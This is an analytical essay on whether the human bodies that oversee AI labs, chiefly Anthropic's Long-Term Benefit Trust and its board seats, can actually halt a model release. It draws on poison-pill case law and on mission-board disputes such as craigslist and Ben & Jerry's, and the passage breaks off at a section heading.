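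According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, a majority of the seven founders decides how their share votes. Four founders can thus fill three seats on the board. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, who would then choose those three directors.

The trust's majority also depends on filling all four of its seats. In October, the directors it had elected were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, and the Chinese news site iFeng still reported one vacancy on the board in late October. That left the trust with three of the six sitting directors. A tied motion normally fails, so they could not order a halt unless one of the other three joined them.

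The old certificate made the vacancy an even bigger problem, because it let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the board had tied on whether to approve a release, Dario Amodei could have cast the deciding vote to approve it. Anthropic replaced that certificate when it listed, so a tester should check whether the new one keeps the rule. loops had urged the trust to fill the seat, which would restore the trust's majority.

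The trust has four trustees, and its fifth place was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader, chairs it. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. With four trustees, a vote can tie. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit, so one who often disagreed with the others could presumably lose the place within a year.

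Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That description is fair, because none of the four trustees is best known for work on AI safety. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's foundation board, was one of the trust's original members. Expertise matters because the trustees may receive a technical warning and not see how serious it is.

The trust's directors are better placed than its trustees to hear about problems. KSL reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. A tester should check whether the trust agreement and the directors' duties of confidentiality allow them to tell the trustees what they learn on the committee. If not, the trustees, who have the power to replace directors, might know much less than the directors do.

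### How a decision by the trust could be blocked

Suppose the board has all seven members, and the trustees want to stop a release that the chief executive supports.

1. A majority of the trustees agrees to act.
2. They ask the four directors they elected to stop the release. If all four agree, the board can order a halt by four votes to three, and the trustees don't need to replace anyone.
3. If some of the four refuse, the trustees remove them and elect others.
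4. For one of the four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse to accept the change and refer it to the employees.
5. The employees vote, and their decision settles who holds the seat.

凤凰网 describes a fourth stage in which one of the trust's directors is a "designated" director. When the trust nominates someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can withhold approval and send the matter to a staff vote. The employees' Class E shares appear to exist partly for this vote.

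The check applies to only one of the seven seats, but that seat gives the trust its majority. The trust can freely choose three directors and the founders can choose three, so the designated director has the deciding vote on a divided board. This is probably what Mowshowitz means when he concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

The nominating committee isn't independent of management either, because Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is a member. Stock exchange rules normally reserve such a committee for independent directors, but they exempt companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board, and this exemption allowed Amodei to join the committee, which can obstruct the trust.

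The trustees would have some ways around the committee. They could remove the designated director for cause, but they would have to allege misconduct, and an honest disagreement about safety isn't usually misconduct. The trust's directors could also try to change who sits on the nominating committee, since boards normally choose their own committees. That would require a board majority, which the trust probably wouldn't have if it needed to replace the designated director. The charter might also protect the committee's members.

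There are good arguments for giving employees a vote. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 partly because almost the whole staff opposed them, which they had no way of finding out in advance. A trust that won a staff vote would have public proof of support, and engineers who had voted for its candidate should be more willing to carry out the new board's orders. But employees with shares would be voting on something that could affect their own wealth. 凤凰网 writes that Anthropic seems to have made a formal rule out of the kind of employee power that brought Altman back.

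A staff vote would also take time. A tester should find out how long the committee has to object, how soon the employees must vote, and who holds the seat in the meantime. If the seat stays empty, the board could be deadlocked three to three while the company releases the model. A referral would then cause enough delay that management wouldn't need to win the vote.

The way the trust votes could also cause delay. Delaware law lets shareholders act by written consent without a meeting unless the charter forbids it, as many listed companies' charters do for ordinary shareholders. If Anthropic's charter made the trust wait for an annual meeting, its power to replace directors would be nearly useless in an emergency, so the tester needs to find the exact clause.

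At Anthropic, four directors elected by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but the founders' votes could keep him on the board, which his sister chairs. His successor would then answer to a board that included both of them. OpenAI's directors didn't have this problem because they removed Altman from the board when they dismissed him as chief executive.

| Decision at Anthropic | Who may act | By what vote | On what information | Who can undo it |
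|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Ambiguous: probably management, unless the board intervenes | Known: a majority of directors, so four of seven | Ambiguous: the board has a safety committee, but the trust may not get notice of releases | Known: a later board vote |
| Train a model | Ambiguous: as for a release | Known: as for a release | Ambiguous: as for a release | Known: a later board vote |
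| Dismiss the chief executive | Known: the board | Known: a majority of directors | Ambiguous: depends on what managers report | Known: a later board vote |
| Merge or sell the company | Known: the board and the voting shareholders | Known: a majority of each, so the founders can block a deal | Ambiguous: the trust had a right to notice before the IPO | Ambiguous: depends on the terms of the deal |
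| Change the charter | Known: the board and the voting shareholders | Ambiguous: some clauses may need more than a majority | Ambiguous: the trust's notice rights may not cover every change | Known: a later amendment |

The final row has an exception. Delaware law normally lets shareholders of a class vote separately on a charter amendment that harms that class's special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it should be able to veto an ordinary attempt to take away its board seats.

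### How the trust itself could be changed

Anthropic wrote the trust's predecessor, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into investment documents in 2021 and replaced it with the trust before the committee had elected any directors. In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and described two ways of changing it. Most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, under what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

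Critics saw the lack of figures in Anthropic's description as a serious gap. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that the unpublished agreement would clearly show that the trust had no real power. If a few large investors could easily reach the threshold, the trustees could act only when those investors allowed it.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause on voting thresholds from an earlier charter and tentatively connects it with the failsafe. The clause offered two routes. One required agreement from a set share of the founders' voting stock, at least half of the Series A preferred stock (from Anthropic's first big funding round), and at least 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred stock. The other required 85% of all general voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own share. This second route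 could work without the founders' agreement unless they and their allies held more than 15% of those votes.

By October 2026 the certificate no longer included this route. loops found no clause that let shareholders override the trust, and noted that converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock would require the trust's consent. loops therefore reasoned that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has since published.

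The 85% threshold remained in place after the IPO. 凤凰网 reports that the trust will continue until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw with the board's approval. It remains unclear which votes count towards the 85%, and whether shareholders could use this route while the founders still have their special share.

Ending the trust takes 85% of the vote. If only Class A shares count, any group with more than 15% of them can protect the trust. If the rule covers all general voting power, as it did in the earlier charter, the founders' special share would carry 50.1% of the vote and could block the change alone. With the founders' backing, ending the trust would take another 34.9 percentage points from the 49.9 that belong to Class A, or about 70% of Class A votes.

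Turnout also matters if the rule requires 85% of all existing votes rather than 85% of votes cast, because not voting then has the same effect as voting for the trust. At 80% turnout, even a unanimous vote would fail. Companies with many small shareholders often struggle to get very high turnout, so this version of the rule would make the trust quite secure against investors.

Anthropic's biggest suppliers, Amazon and Google, should have little direct influence over such a vote because they hold Class N stock, which has almost no voting power. Zinner puts Amazon's holding at 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google's at 13.4%, assuming the banks don't use their option to buy extra shares. Class N stock generally becomes voting Class A stock if Amazon or Google sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the mix of voters could change considerably over time.

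The trust's position will also change as the founders leave. They can give up their special share ten years after the IPO, and they lose it automatically once fewer than three of them remain. Ordinary shareholders would then fill the three seats outside the trust's control, the 85% rule would no longer account for the founders' share, and the board would move to its staggered terms.

Staggered terms protect the board from a hostile buyer but could also weaken the trust. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors on a staggered board only for cause. Unless the charter makes an exception for the trust, the trustees would have to wait for the terms of the directors they elected to end, and replacing all four could take three annual elections. The Anthropic filing describes the trust as "generally" able to elect and remove its directors. A tester should ask what exceptions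 "generally" covers, and whether there will be more after the founders leave.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its share. According to KSL, if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. The company would keep its stated purpose, but nobody independent would choose directors to pursue it.

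OpenAI's foundation board is therefore harder for outsiders to remove than Anthropic's trustees and can act more directly, but it shares many of its directors with the company it oversees. Anthropic's trustees are separate from the company's board and can't stop anything until they win control of it. A tester with limited time should focus on the foundation board's willingness to support the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, and on the designated director's seat at Anthropic.

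### Labs with no mission guardian

Some of the leading labs have no body like this. Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's share classes with the structures that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk use. At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so the table is easy to fill in. He can stop a release or a training run himself. The board could dismiss him, but he could then replace the directors, and no merger or charter change can pass without his votes.

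This kind of control isn't necessarily worse in an emergency. A controlling founder who believed a model was dangerous could halt it within the hour, and investors couldn't vote to reverse the decision. But founder control fails when the founder wants to release a dangerous model, because no one inside the company could overrule the founder. The only checks left would be persuasion, resignations, lawsuits and regulators.

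The New York Times, Lichtenberg's third comparison, is closer to Anthropic's trust. A family trust holds most of a special class of shares that elects a majority of the directors, partly to protect the paper's independence. But the family also has a financial stake in the company, whereas Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in Anthropic. The trustees can oppose a profitable release more easily because they gain nothing from it, but they also can't rely on a large shareholding if investors and staff turn against them.

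## What happened when poison pills were first challenged

No court is known to have ruled on whether OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, or whether Anthropic's trust can replace a director against management's wishes. The poison pill was just as untried in 1984. Since then, hostile buyers have looked for ways around pills, one buyer has deliberately triggered one, and Delaware judges have upheld some and struck down others.

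### How a pill works

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, so the company is worth $1,000. Its pill is triggered when a buyer reaches 20% of the shares. A raider (a buyer the board doesn't want) reaches the trigger by buying 20 shares for $200. Every other shareholder may now buy one new share at half price for each share they own.

They buy 80 new shares at $5, which brings in $400. The company is now worth $1,400 and has 180 shares, so each share is worth about $7.78. The raider's stake has fallen from 20% to 11%, and its value from $200 to about $156. The other shareholders have gained the $44 that the raider lost.

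At a company worth $10 billion, the same terms would cost a raider with a 20% stake about $444 million. Real pills can be harsher, and companies usually choose terms that cut the raider's stake by about half, according to *Moran v. Household International*, a set of teaching notes from Open Casebook. The notes compare the pill to mutually assured destruction because boards adopt it hoping nobody will ever cross the trigger.

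Until someone triggers the pill, the board can redeem the rights, cancelling them for a token payment. A raider can therefore negotiate with the directors, ask a judge to strike down the pill, or start a proxy fight, which is a campaign to persuade shareholders to elect new directors who will redeem the rights.

### A ruling on the device and a standard for its use

Household International, a finance, car rental and grocery company, adopted one of the first pills in August 1984. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Moran v. Household Intern., Inc* (1985) records that the board approved it by 14 votes to 2, with no bid pending. John Moran, a director who also chaired Household's largest shareholder and had talked about buying Household himself, sued over the pill.

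Lawyers call Household's early design a flip-over. Shareholders received rights if anyone bought 20% of the company or announced an offer for 30%. Each right let its holder buy $200 of the acquirer's stock for $100, but only if a merger followed, so the plan diluted the acquirer's own stock.

In November 1985 the court rejected the claim that the pill was invalid in itself (a facial challenge). It left for later any claim that directors had misused a pill in a particular case (an as-applied challenge). When a real bid came, it would hold the directors to "the same fiduciary standards" as a board choosing any other defence. *Share Purchase Rights Plans* (1987), a memo by Wachtell Lipton, the law firm that designed the pill, quotes that passage, along with the court's view that planning ahead might reduce the risk of poor judgment under the pressure of a bid. Anyone writing override rules for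 a lab could make the same argument for settling them before a crisis.

The standard for judging later uses comes from *Unocal*, a ruling from the same year about an oil company that offered to buy back shares from everyone except a raider. In a takeover fight, judges look harder before giving a board the usual deference of the business judgment rule, because the directors may be trying to save their own jobs. As Noble (2010), in *Selectica, Inc. v. Versata Enterprises, Inc*, explains, the directors must show two things:

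1. They had reasonable grounds to believe that the company faced a danger, and they had investigated in good faith.
2. Their response was reasonable in relation to the danger. It fails if it coerces shareholders or leaves them no realistic way to replace the board.

A board that shows both gets the usual deference. Its evidence counts for more if most of its members are independent outsiders, especially if they took professional advice. Directors can still be wrong about which dangers justify a pill. In 2010, for instance, a judge rejected the pill that craigslist had adopted to protect its community-minded culture.

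*Unocal* concerns defences against a change of control, so a judge probably wouldn't apply it to an ordinary decision to delay a model. The case would matter more if a lab's board adopted a defence to stop its guardian from replacing directors. Its two requirements are also useful for writing the minutes of any override, which should record what the danger was, how the guardian checked it, and why a smaller step wouldn't have been enough.

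A court can block the use of a power that is valid on paper. In 2004 Conrad Black, who controlled the newspaper group Hollinger International, changed its bylaws to abolish a committee of directors who stood in the way of a deal giving the Barclay brothers control. According to Potter Anderson's *A Note of Caution*, the judge found that the changes complied with Delaware's corporation statute but struck them down because Black's side had made them in bad faith. He also upheld a pill that the company had adopted against the deal. The case is unusually close to a lab's situation because the opponent was a controlling insider. It suggests that a guardian could win in court even against people who had followed the written rules, but would need evidence of their motives.

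### How James Goldsmith got around a pill

Four months before the *Moran* ruling, the Anglo-French financier Sir James Goldsmith beat a flip-over pill at Crown Zellerbach, a San Francisco paper and timber company. In 1984 Crown Zellerbach had become the first company to adopt Wachtell Lipton's plan, which had a 20% trigger.

For several months the pill seemed to work, and someone testing it in May 1985 would probably have judged it effective. In April Goldsmith offered to buy the whole company, but only if the directors redeemed the rights (Los Angeles Times' *$1.13 Billion Bid for All of Zellerbach* (1985)). He then made a formal offer of $42.50 a share (Los Angeles Times' *Zellerbach Has No Comment on Tender Offer*). The directors kept the pill and worked on a plan to restructure the company, and he dropped the offer. He also ran three candidates for the board in May, and early counts suggested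 that only one had won (Los Angeles Times' *Goldsmith May Get Zellerbach Seat* (1985)).

But the pill would dilute only a buyer who later merged with the company, and Goldsmith didn't need a merger. He bought shares on the open market instead. By late July he had 51.3% of them and was chairman, and his investment partnership had six of the eleven board seats, according to Time's *Business Notes* (1985). Wachtell Lipton puts his average price at $41 a share, less than he had offered in April.

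The pill had failed to keep Goldsmith out, but it still gave the remaining shareholders some protection, because it made a merger that would squeeze them out very expensive. In December Goldsmith agreed to split the company with James River, a paper manufacturer. By Wachtell Lipton's estimate, the other shareholders got James River stock worth about $48 for each of their shares. The Los Angeles Times' *James River, Goldsmith Divide Up Zellerbach in a $1.5-Billion Deal* reported that James River, though a friendly buyer, would pull out if lawsuits over the pill threatened its own shareholders.

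Wachtell Lipton wrote two years later that it had knowingly left the gap open because it wanted a court to rule on a modest version first. The firm had an obvious interest in presenting the gap as a choice, but its explanation is plausible, since courts did give mixed rulings on stronger versions. Either way, Crown Zellerbach's directors lost control of the company. A tester should ask the people who drafted a guardian's powers what they left out and why, because they may already know where the gaps are.

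Harold Simmons, another raider, bought a majority of NL Industries on the open market despite its pill. Meanwhile, lawyers were turning to the flip-in, the design in the 100-share example, which lets everyone else buy the target's own shares at a discount as soon as someone crosses the threshold. By July 1987 Wachtell Lipton was recommending a flip-over and a flip-in together at a 20% trigger, and it counted more than 450 companies with pills. A Delaware court upheld a flip-in pill in 1990.

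Goldsmith wanted Crown Zellerbach's timberland, and he got it without taking the step that would have diluted him. An order that stops a model's "release" could have the same kind of gap, because a lab might earn much of the model's commercial value by using it internally or by giving a few large customers a "preview". A tester should therefore try to reach the dangerous result without doing the act the clause names.

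### Pills that tied the next board's hands

After flip-in pills blocked Goldsmith's approach, a raider's best remaining option was to win a board election and have the new directors redeem the rights. Some companies tried to block this strategy too.

Toll Brothers, a homebuilder, adopted a pill in 1997 with a 15% trigger and a "dead hand" clause, which let only the directors then in office, or successors they had endorsed, cancel it. Even if a raider had won every board seat, the new directors could not have cancelled the pill. No raider had appeared, but a shareholder sued, and in *Carmody v. Toll Brothers* (1998) a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that the clause gave some directors more power than others, which only a company's charter can do, and that it pressured shareholders to vote for the incumbents.

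Quickturn Design Systems, which made equipment for checking chip designs, tried a milder version during an actual takeover bid. Mentor Graphics made a hostile offer for the company in August 1998 and set out to replace its board. Quickturn's pill also had a 15% trigger. The directors amended it so that a newly elected board would have to wait six months before redeeming it to help a buyer that had backed the new board's election.

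The Delaware Supreme Court struck down Quickturn's delayed-redemption clause in December, even though the clause lasted only six months and covered only one kind of deal. The court held that the clause would stop new directors from fully doing their job on a matter of fundamental importance, and that a company must put any such limit in its charter.

Both rulings depended partly on where the company had written the limit. Anthropic's trust should be fairly safe from a similar challenge because its special share comes from the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's safety committee may be more vulnerable, since part of its authority over the business depends on a contract with the foundation. Someone defying the committee could argue that the contract takes away decisions that belong to the company's board. Delaware weakened that argument in 2024 by letting companies sign contracts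 with shareholders that restrict the board, but a tester should still check whether OpenAI's certificate repeats the committee's powers.

*Quickturn* could also help a guardian. If Anthropic's trust were about to elect new directors and the old board passed a rule barring them from halting a release for six months, the new directors could cite *Quickturn* to challenge it. They would have a much weaker argument against an ordinary commercial contract, such as a promise to deliver a model to a cloud company by a certain date, because boards routinely bind their successors with such contracts.

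### The buyer who set off a pill on purpose

Selectica was a small Californian software company that had never made an annual profit. It had about $160 million in past losses, which it could use to reduce taxes on future profits. US law restricts that benefit if large shareholders' holdings rise by more than 50 percentage points over three years, and at Selectica the figure was already about 40. In November 2008 the board learned that Trilogy, a competitor, had bought more than 5% of the stock. The board responded by cutting the trigger of its pill from 15% to 4.99%. Existing large shareholders could add only half a percentage point more without triggering it.

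Trilogy held 6.1% by then, partly through its subsidiary Versata. On 19 December it deliberately went over its limit, to 6.7%. Its chief financial officer testified that it did so to bring "clarity and urgency" to the two companies' talks. He wanted Selectica to buy back Trilogy's shares, repay a debt early, give up a software licence and pay $5 million. The pill gave Selectica's board ten days to decide whether to excuse the purchase. According to Noble, the directors met seven times in two weeks and asked Trilogy three times to stop buying while they considered, but Trilogy refused each time.

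The standard flip-in would have let every other shareholder use each share they held to buy $36 of new stock for $18. But Selectica's shares were trading at $0.69, so someone with 1,000 shares, worth $690, would have needed $18,000 to use all their rights. An adviser also warned that uneven buying might cause the ownership change the board was trying to prevent. On 2 January 2009 the board chose a gentler method, giving everyone except Trilogy and Versata one free new share for each share they owned. Trilogy's holding fell from 6.7% to about 3.3%.

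Nobody had worked out how to give new shares to every investor except the buyer. *The Resurgent Rights Plan* (2009), a paper for lawyers who advise on pills, explains that many investors hold shares through brokers, so Selectica needed the brokers to confirm which accounts did not belong to the buyer. Trading in the stock stopped from 5 January to 4 February while the company and its advisers invented a procedure. About 3% of the new shares went into a trust until their owners could prove they were eligible. The paper recommends writing such a procedure into every pill beforehand.

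Noble upheld the board's actions in February 2010, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that October. It found that Selectica's pills still left shareholders able to win a proxy fight, according to Potter Anderson's *Versata Enterprises, Inc., and Trilogy Inc. v. Selectica, Inc., et al*. Bayard (2010), a Delaware law firm, pointed out that the court did not approve 4.99% triggers in general, so even the first successful use of a modern pill doesn't guarantee that courts will uphold the next one.

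In terms of the five steps, Selectica's board decided and acted with legal force within two weeks, but carrying out the decision froze trading in the stock for a month. A legal review would have missed the problem, because the board clearly had the power to issue the shares. Someone might have found it in an afternoon by asking the people who would issue the shares to list every task involved. At a lab, the overlooked tasks are more likely to involve partners' cloud platforms and copies of the model already in use.

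Selectica's directors also avoided using the strongest version of their power because it might have destroyed what they were protecting. Anthropic's trustees could face a similar problem if the upheaval from replacing directors drove away the lab's safety researchers. A guardian with a smaller option, such as a short delay, is more likely to act.

### How long and how broadly a board can use a pill

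*Moran* left open how long a board could keep its pill in the face of a serious offer. Lawyers argued about this for 25 years, according to Wolfe, Shannon and Ashman's *Practical Lessons to Be Learned Concerning Poison Pills*. Air Products, a supplier of industrial gases, then put the question to the test by trying to buy its competitor Airgas, gradually raising its offer to $70 a share in cash. Airgas had a pill with a 15% trigger and a staggered board, which a bidder couldn't take over in a single election. Its directors thought the company was worth at least $78 a share.

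Air Products won the first election, which put its three nominees on the nine-member board. It had hoped they would help get the deal through. But after seeing the company from the inside and taking advice, they agreed with the other directors that $70 was too low.

In February 2011 the judge, William Chandler, let Airgas keep its pill. He wrote that he thought it had served its purpose, because shareholders had had plenty of time to learn about the offer, but he considered himself bound by earlier rulings that left the decision to a board acting in good faith. Air Products gave up, and in 2015 another company, Air Liquide, agreed to pay $143 a share. The later price doesn't prove that $70 was a bad offer in 2011, though it makes the refusal look wise.

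The pill and the staggered board were much stronger together than either was alone, so a tester who read only one document would have underestimated the defence. The three new directors are an even more useful warning for Anthropic's trust, whose main power is to choose directors. People it elects to stop a release may change their minds once on the board. That would be good if they had learned that the danger was exaggerated, but bad if management had controlled everything they saw.

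The pill adopted by the Williams Companies, which runs gas pipelines, became a test of how broad a pill could be. The board adopted it in March 2020, after the pandemic and an oil price war had cut the company's share price by more than half. Nobody was trying to take over the company, but the board wanted to keep out activist investors, who typically buy a modest stake and press for changes.

In *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation*, McCormick (2021) found the pill's combination of features more extreme than any her court had reviewed. The pill was triggered at 5% ownership, and the board could treat investors as one group if they knowingly acted in parallel and, for example, attended the same meetings. Under a "daisy chain" clause, two investors who had never spoken could be grouped together if each had acted in concert with the same third investor.

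Most directors admitted that they had not read the plan's key features before the lawsuit. The board settled on the plan at a meeting where it had no draft, and formally approved it the next day at a forty-minute meeting. The general counsel had recommended the second meeting to show that the board had given the matter proper thought. The exemption for passive investors appears to have contained a drafting mistake, an "and" that made investors meet every condition when the board had meant to offer alternatives. Williams had a standard pill ready "on the shelf", but none of its representatives could describe the details at trial. Someone testing a lab's guardian could start by asking each member to explain, without notes, what they can order and how.

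McCormick accepted for the sake of argument that the rapid, secret buying of shares might be a legitimate concern, but she ruled that the pill was a disproportionate response. She blocked it in late February 2021, after it had been in force for eleven of its planned twelve months, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld her decision later that year. An invalid power can evidently have most of its effect before a judge stops it. A guardian's legally doubtful order might therefore last long enough to prevent harm, but if management used legally doubtful means to block the guardian, those might also last until the model is released.

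These precedents could change. Noble called the basic legitimacy of pills settled law, but the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk has argued that federal courts could strike down state rules on pills for conflicting with federal law. Thompson's *Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court* (2025) leaves open whether court decisions, new legislation and companies' moves to other states since 2024 will disrupt Delaware's pattern. A legal opinion on an override should therefore be dated and updated as the law changes.

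### Whether an unused power is a weak one

Selectica's pill was the first modern one a buyer had triggered, more than twenty years after *Moran*. Open Casebook nevertheless concludes that no Delaware company can now be acquired without its board's agreement. If that is right, pills are rarely triggered because they work so well, and a lab could make the same claim about a guardian that has never overruled anyone.

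Few companies now keep a pill in force. Williams's bankers counted 946 active pills at the end of 2009 and 55 at the end of 2019. Boards may still value pills without keeping one in force, because they can adopt one almost overnight, as Williams did.

The argument that pills deter buyers is convincing because there is evidence that buyers took the threat seriously. Goldsmith made his first offer conditional on the removal of the rights. Without the pill, Air Products could have tried to buy a majority directly from shareholders, but it spent a year on lawsuits and a board election instead. It is harder to tell how many bids pills prevented, because staggered boards, state takeover laws and the cost of borrowing also discourage buyers.

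A pill also deters only buyers who expect to lose more than they gain. Triggering Selectica's pill cost the buyer just under $1 million, according to *The Resurgent Rights Plan*. The buyer was asking for $5 million, so a one-in-five chance of getting it would have covered the loss. At a lab, executives might gain far more from a release than they would lose by defying a guardian, particularly if they expected to get their jobs back.

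A board's threat to use its pill is fairly credible because the raider's loss goes mostly to the other shareholders, who elect the directors. An override usually costs a lab's own investors and staff money, so management may doubt that the guardian would go through with it. Boards that relied on a pill also won in *Moran*, *Selectica* and *Airgas*, whereas the best-known override at an AI lab ended with Sam Altman back in charge after five days.

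A board also usually finds out about a raider, because US securities law requires investors who want to influence a company to disclose a stake above 5%. A lab's guardian depends much more on what management tells it. Managers who fear an override might make a model safer, but they might also tell the guardian less.

The deterrence defence is therefore most believable for a power like the OpenAI committee's right to halt a release, provided managers expect the committee to learn of problems and act on them. Managers would then have good reason to fix a model before presenting it. That should leave a record, such as a dated message in which someone postpones a launch or adds a safeguard because the committee would object. A tester should ask for several examples and check them with the engineers involved. If the lab can't produce any, the tester shouldn't count the lack of overrides in the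 guardian's favour.

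## What happened when mission-protecting boards, trusts and charters were challenged

The disputes closest to an AI lab's situation are those in which someone used a legal power to protect a mission and someone else resisted. The mission's defenders lost most of these disputes. Two Dutch foundations had the clearest wins, and both could act without help from the people they were opposing.

### craigslist's culture in court

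craigslist, the classified advertising site, had two people in charge: its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster. They owned most of the shares and ran the site largely as a community service, with nearly all its adverts free. eBay bought the remaining 28.4% in 2004, and in June 2007 it launched a competing site, as its contract allowed.

Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, recounts what happened next. The two men asked eBay to sell its shares. When eBay refused, they spent six months planning a response with their lawyers, and on 1 January 2008 they adopted three measures:

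- A poison pill stopped eBay from buying more shares and made its stake harder to sell.
- A staggered board made it impossible for eBay to elect a director on its own.
- Any shareholder who gave craigslist the first chance to buy their shares got one new share for every five. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted and eBay declined, which cut its stake to 24.9%.

eBay sued. In September 2010 William Chandler, who would rule on the Airgas pill five months later, cancelled the pill and the share offer but let the staggered board stand. He applied the same enhanced scrutiny that public companies' pills receive, as the law firm Skadden explains in *The eBay Decision* (2010). The directors said they were protecting craigslist's culture. According to Haas (2010), in *Delaware Chancery Rescinds Poison Pill at Craigslist*, the judge found that they had failed to prove that this culture was "palpable" and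 distinctive. He also objected to the goal itself, because directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't use a pill to defend a policy of not making money for shareholders.

Two of the three measures therefore failed at the third step, legal force, after 32 months in effect. The mission survived anyway, because Newmark and Buckmaster still had most of the votes. eBay sold its shares back to craigslist in 2015.

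Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, so OpenAI and Anthropic can point to a public purpose in their charters, which craigslist could not. But a guardian who tells a judge that a release threatens the lab's "safety culture" might have the same trouble craigslist had in proving such a threat. A tester should ask what documents the guardian would file as evidence.

### How Unilever got around Ben & Jerry's board

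When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that it could not dismiss. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a board with nine of its eleven seats held by independent directors. These directors chose their own successors, and only the other independent directors could remove them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could block the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that harmed the brand. Unilever had primary responsibility for finance and operations. It also appointed the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately answered.

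The two sides kept their conflicts private for twenty years. The board says in its own lawsuit that it objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open. If so, the board successfully overrode Unilever without outsiders knowing. This account deserves some caution because it comes from a party to the lawsuit.

The public fight was over Israel. In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added a sentence to the announcement promising to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted that sentence and complained to NBC News, but it did not control the company's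 website.

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him the permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The settlement made the board's order pointless before it took effect.

The independent directors went to court on 5 July, after the transfer had closed. Under the merger agreement, any breach would be treated as causing irreparable damage and would entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. In August Judge Andrew Carter refused to grant one because he found the harm they predicted, such as customer confusion, too speculative. Such a clause evidently doesn't guarantee an injunction, so a guardian also needs to have evidence of the harm ready before the dispute starts.

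The parties settled in December 2022. Zinger kept the business, and Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever later added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. In March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that Unilever had reasonably rejected the first groups Mittal chose. The board sued again that November, alleging that Unilever had blocked its public statements and threatened to sue directors personally, which Unilever denied.

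Judged by the five steps, the board learned of the issue and made a decision, though the announcement came a year after its resolution. The 2022 case ended before a judge could rule on whether the sale was a brand decision or a financial one, so it is still unknown whether the board's order had legal force. The same argument could arise at OpenAI, because the term "safety and security issues" is undefined. The fourth step clearly failed, since the people who had to carry out the order worked for Unilever's chief executive.

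### How Magnum replaced the board

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Around the same time, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. The limit disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independents resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the other two both had links to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

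The former directors added these changes to their lawsuit, and in March the Ben & Jerry's Foundation won permission to join the suit (Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026)). Unilever had stopped funding the foundation, which used to get about $5 million a year, after accusing its trustees of resisting an audit.

On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of Ben & Jerry's ten claims against Unilever and part of an eighth. The merger agreement gave an exhaustive list of the board's powers, which did not include suing on the company's behalf. Castel acknowledged that this was "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board (quoted in Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over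 missed payments (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026).

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace the foundation entirely. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that co-founder Ben Cohen considers the appointments improper, while the company says they follow the merger agreement. Magnum has also accused Mittal of fostering a toxic culture (*Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, Claims Journal, 2026), and Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

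A tester at a lab should look for the two gaps that hurt this board. One is a rule on who may serve, such as a term limit or a code of conduct, that the guardian's opponents can change. The other is a power that the guardian has no right to enforce in court. The tester should also check whether the lab would cover a guardian's personal legal costs, since few people will keep fighting if they might lose their house.

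### Dutch foundations with an option on shares

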